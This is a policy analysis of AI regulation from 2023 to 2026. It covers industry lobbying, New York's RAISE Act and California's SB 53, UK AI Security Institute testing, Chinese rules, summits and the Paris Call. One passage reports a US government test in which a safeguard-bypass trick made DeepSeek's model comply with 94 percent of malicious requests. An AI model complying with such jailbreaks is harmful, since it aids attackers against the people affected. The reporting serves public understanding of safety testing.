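AI companies spend far more on lobbying in Washington than they did when Satariano and Kang were reporting. OpenAI spent about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000 in 2023 and slightly more than OpenAI in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million in 2025 on lobbying about all subjects, including AI.

In *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* (2025), Kang reported that companies which had invited regulation in 2023 now wanted the new administration to block state AI laws and declare that they could legally train models on copyrighted work. The companies became bolder after an election had brought in a government that already disliked regulation, so politics was shaping the lobbying as well as being shaped by it.

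Election spending is newer. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its main target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which Carson helped found. By late that month, an affiliate of Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million against Bores, and an affiliate of Public First Action had spent $450,000 for him. Leading the Future's side attacked his work for Palantir, whose software immigration officers use, rather than his AI law.

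Spending of this kind does not prove influence. Voters in a crowded primary had many other reasons to choose among the candidates, so the result is not evidence of what the advertisements did. Donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, and companies hire more lobbyists when regulation looks likely, so high spending may mean an industry is losing. Better evidence would be a bill that changed in the direction companies wanted while they were lobbying for the change.

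The RAISE Act comes close to that. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | After the deal with Hochul |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
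| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Largest fine | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dedicated state office | None | New office in the financial regulator |

An early version also required outside audits. CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. This pattern fits the claim about industry influence well. CSIS finds it across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and bills that matched what companies already did became law.

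Yet the companies didn't get everything. New York kept a reporting deadline much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and Hochul signed the law shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws. She also had her own reason to soften it, because matching California would spare companies two conflicting sets of rules. Opposition to audits in 2025 mostly delayed them. Illinois approved a frontier-model bill in 2026 that does require outside audits. In September 2026 California began to require independent audits of chatbots for risks to children, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). New York followed in October with a ban on chatbot features that encourage children to harm themselves or to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

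A law that copies industry practice can still constrain companies. Unlike the White House commitments, SB 53 makes publishing a safety plan a legal duty that the state can enforce with fines. But a law modelled on current practice requires little of the most careful companies, and it lets companies decide what counts as careful.

Anthropic has supported some regulation that its competitors resisted. It endorsed SB 53, opposed the ten-year moratorium, and published its own proposed framework to inform the debates over state laws. Satariano and Kang's worry about AI makers helping to write the rules therefore applies as much to a company that asks for rules as to one that resists them. A large developer can afford compliance costs that a small competitor can't, although SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act reduce that advantage by putting their main duties on large companies.

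### Could Congress have stalled anyway?

Congress's procedures make it easier to block a law than to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Companies that opposed federal rules could therefore get their way by waiting, whether or not their lobbying changed anyone's mind. When much of the industry wanted Congress to override state laws, it lost 99 to 1 in the Senate, which suggests that it did not have a firm hold on Congress.

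The passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act fits several explanations. Meta and Google supported it, as we would expect if industry influence affects which bills pass. But members of Congress could also understand the harm without technical training, and both parties wanted to stop it. The act's passage is therefore little evidence of which obstacle matters most for laws on frontier models.

Party control explains more of the difference between Washington and the states. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states approved their frontier-model bills. In Washington, Democrats lost control of the House in January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, no party with a similar interest in AI safety rules has controlled both Congress and the presidency, and Trump will still be president when Democrats take over Congress.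 Kang reported early on the shift to the states, writing in *States Take Up A.I. Regulation Amid Federal Standstill* (2024) that California legislators had advanced about 30 AI measures in a month. Party doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 and nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium.

Preemption then made agreement harder among people who wanted federal rules. Obernolte and Trahan offered companies a single standard in exchange for audits and transparency, but safety groups thought preemption was too much to concede when states were already passing laws. With each new state law, companies have more reason to want a federal standard, and the laws' supporters have more to lose from one. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms,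 though they think the elections could also bring a federal standard.

Fear of losing to China is the hardest explanation to separate from lobbying, since companies encourage it and many officials sincerely share it. Trump's government has made winning the AI race with China its main reason for deregulation. Its behaviour in 2026 suggests that the fear was more than an excuse to please the industry, because it imposed a binding and costly rule on a leading American company when it saw the danger as foreign. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House considered reviewing such models before release, but the order Trump signed in early June made the reviews voluntary. Less than two weeks later, as CSIS recounts, the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model,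 Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen.

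## Did governments stay divided, and were Britain and China also behind?

The American export controls of June 2026 cut off allies as well as rivals. Satariano and Kang had described distrust between allies three years earlier. In May 2023 Margrethe Vestager met Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, and Gina Raimondo in Luleå, Sweden. When the talks ended two days later, Vestager promised a transatlantic code of conduct for AI "within weeks". No shared code had appeared by December, and the United States had announced its own guidelines.

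At Luleå, according to the reporters' unnamed source, Blinken criticised European rules that could harm American companies. Thierry Breton, a European commissioner, replied that Washington could not dictate European policy. A State Department spokesperson said Blinken had stressed the need for a "unified approach". Both accounts could be true, since a government may want a unified approach based on its own policy.

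Officials on both sides told the reporters that they had cooperated, and pointed to the voluntary code that the Group of 7 (G7) published in October 2023. They had a point, since both Washington and Brussels backed the code within five months of Luleå. It asks developers to test models before release and to report incidents. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began collecting companies' reports on how they follow it. But companies choose whether to submit these reports, and no government can fine them for breaking the code.

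Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China. Satariano and Kang summed up its result as "a deal to keep talking". That summary leaves out the summit's most practical result, a separate agreement, which China did not join, for governments to test leading companies' new models before release. In May 2024, however, a committee of British MPs found that the country's new testing institute could not get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The MPs asked the next government to name the developers that had refused.

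### Britain learned to test models but not to stop them

Satariano and Kang reported that Britain considered its existing laws adequate. They were describing a March 2023 policy under which regulators of medicines, finance, personal data and other fields would each oversee AI in their own area. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* praises this arrangement as adaptable but warns that many of the regulators lack money, powers and technical expertise. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called the resulting law "patchy and confused". The committee objected that no single body coordinates the regulators and that developers can pass liability on to weaker organisations that use their systems.

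In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has about £80 million a year and is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Its testers recently found that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute is good evidence against the claim that governments know too little about AI, because Britain built up real expertise within about two years. However, Britain did not follow it with a law regulating frontier models.

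Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with Donald Trump's new administration. The government had still not introduced it by December 2026.

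In the autumn of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's access to models became uncertain. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied against the request and announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. But he would not promise that the deal would last, because Britain was "reliant on someone else's technology" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

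The institute also has no power to stop a model's release. If it finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the company and advise ministers, but the company can still release the model if it disagrees. Even compulsory testing would only guarantee that the government had the information. *Guardrails for growth*, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British law. One is the lack of a legal right to examine models, and another is the lack of a power to restrict or halt their release. The committee called for an AI Safety Bill and a regulator, since the institute "is not a regulator". Europe, by contrast, has the power to restrict models but few staff to evaluate them.

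Ministers gave several reasons for not legislating. In a letter to the committee in September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" open. Soon afterwards he told Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) replied that Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners can sue developers but the law does not forbid training. A larger weakness in his argument is that keeping developers from training models in Britain does little to protect British people from models trained in California.

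On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute had written to warn him that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control it, though the institute said it remained highly uncertain about this. Burnham proposed four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. He also suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Less than a week later Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent testing before release to become normal.

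Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to do so on 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). The Guardian reported that officials also worried that creating a regulator could end the institute's early access to American systems.

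Taken literally, Reynolds's claim was wrong. The EU has passed such a law, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's stronger argument is that companies might not accept those terms, and the evidence on this is mixed. OpenAI accepted the Italian regulator's terms in 2023, but they were easy to meet. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company would lose less by staying away. If it did, British organisations would lose tools that help them find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

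But having no law did not protect Britain's access either, since the White House interrupted that access anyway. A defender of Reynolds could say that Narayan repaired the damage within weeks because relations with Washington were good, and that a new law would have made this harder. If so, Britain's safety testing depends on the goodwill of another government as well as that of the companies.

Reynolds's statement is also some of the best evidence for Satariano and Kang's claim that rivalry between countries holds regulation back, because he gave competition between the United States and China as a reason not to act. But Britain is worried about losing products it cannot make itself, whereas France in 2023 was trying to protect a national champion. Satariano and Kang wrote mostly about governments that wanted to win the race, but many more countries may hold back from regulating because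 they depend on the likely winners.

### China had rules before the article appeared

China fits the article's thesis least well because it regulated generative AI before Europe did. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in April 2023. The final rules took effect on 15 August, almost four months before Satariano and Kang's article appeared and two years before Europe's duties for general-purpose models took effect. An earlier Chinese regulation, dated five days before ChatGPT's release, covered software that generates text or answers questions.

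| Chinese rules | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms; let users turn off personal recommendations |
| "Deep synthesis", or synthetic media | January 2023 | Label content that could mislead people; check users' identities |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; assess and register services that could influence public opinion |
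| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Commits the state to AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight |

The national legislature voted to amend the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the other rules are regulations that needed no such vote. Officials could write them quickly because each dealt with one kind of service or content. China has been slower with a general law on AI. The State Council, its cabinet, listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. Chinese officials were dealing with the same technology in both cases, so the difference suggests that procedure and political priorities affect the pace of regulation at least as much as how fast AI develops.

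Worries about growth also influenced China's rules. The April draft would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final rules asked companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempted research and services not offered to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without following these rules. British MPs have complained about a similar gap in Britain.

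Another reason the rules came quickly was that they served an existing aim of the state. Devex notes that AI systems must "uphold the core socialist values", and officials had long experience of making internet companies censor content. A technical standard of February 2024 set tests for following the rules. Companies were to write at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, covering political dangers and discrimination, and check that it refused at least 95 percent of a sample. Passing this test does not ensure that a model will refuse to help somebody break into a computer network.

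In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre works for a rival government, and it tested downloaded models, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service in China. Even so, the result suggests that control of political content should not be treated as control of dangerous abilities.

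Chinese officials do consider such dangers. A government-backed safety framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of human control, and several Chinese companies have signed safety commitments. But these are voluntary, like most of Britain's arrangements. Unlike British regulators, Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend an AI service, though they have used this power mainly for other purposes. Matching China's speed would be a poor goal if it required the same methods. Mathias Risse, a political philosopher at Harvard, warns that giving a state wide reach over AI without a commitment to rights produces "enforced repression".

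China's record also weakens American companies' warning to Congress that regulation would let China pull ahead. Chinese companies had to register their chatbots before releasing them to the public, and they still built the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A supporter of the warning could answer that content rules burden companies less than safety rules would, and that China's exemption for research protected the work that matters most in the race. But that would only be an argument against slowing research, not against rules for products.

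### Later summits, the Paris Call and the United Nations

The summits after Bletchley moved away from safety, and their names reflected the change. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety plans and not to release models whose risks they could not keep within their own limits. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called an "Action" summit. China signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. India's meeting in February 2026 was called an "Impact" summit. *The AI Race* (2025), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes the summits' theme as a balance between innovation and fairness, safety and inclusivity.

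Governments did agree on one binding text. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States all signed. The treaty is evidence against the claim that rivalry prevents any common rules, but it requires little of AI companies. It binds only states that ratify it, does not cover national security, and lets each state decide how to deal with risks from private companies.

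The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 again addressed the dangers of frontier models. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, faster sharing of information about serious incidents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

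Accounts differ on who signed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy, lists nine countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc's news report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), omits the last three. It also lists ten companies rather than nine, adding Sakana AI of Japan. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power. It sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limit on acceptable risk, so each company may still decide for itself.

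Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss the technology, but Guterres cannot make governments accept limits. In September Trump had gathered leading AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

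Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety there. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Burnham wants to keep the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. If Britain had to wait for an agreement, any reluctant government could block those protections.

### Do governments need the same rules?

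Division between governments can help companies resist rules. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's technology minister, told Satariano and Kang that "weak regulation in another country will affect you". A company can threaten to launch elsewhere, which gives each government a reason to demand less than it wants. The threat can work even if no company states it, as Reynolds's worry about access suggests.

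By late 2026, however, some companies were asking for the restraint that governments could not agree on. White (2026), Anthropic's head in Britain and Ireland, told Byrne's committee in a letter that the company's chief executive had called for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, so it has the same problem as a country that regulates alone. But Anthropic has not been willing to show lawmakers everything they would need to write such rules. In the same letter, White refused to give the committee the passages that Anthropic had removed from METR's report on its research, and conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify.

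Not everybody thinks governments need a single set of rules. Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that the search for one global institution had already faded because AI raises too many different problems, and expected overlapping bodies to share the work. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* suggests that technically advanced countries that already agree may achieve more on some projects by working together, leaving the UN to work on standards and ethics. On this view, the Paris Call's small number of signatories is less of a failure if its members build testing methods that others later adopt.

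Even when governments adopt different rules, one set can also spread to other countries without a treaty. The AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so an American developer may find it cheaper to document a model once, to the European standard, than to keep two sets of records. Governments can also learn from each other's mistakes, which would be harder if they had all adopted Europe's high-risk rules in 2024 and then had to postpone them.

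How much division matters therefore depends on the harm. A country can protect job applicants from biased hiring software whatever its neighbours do, because its courts have jurisdiction over both the employer and the applicant. It cannot protect people in the same way from an open-weight model that is good at hacking, because once a developer anywhere releases the model, criminals can download it and attack people even in countries with the strictest laws. Most of the developers that could release such a model are in the United States and China.
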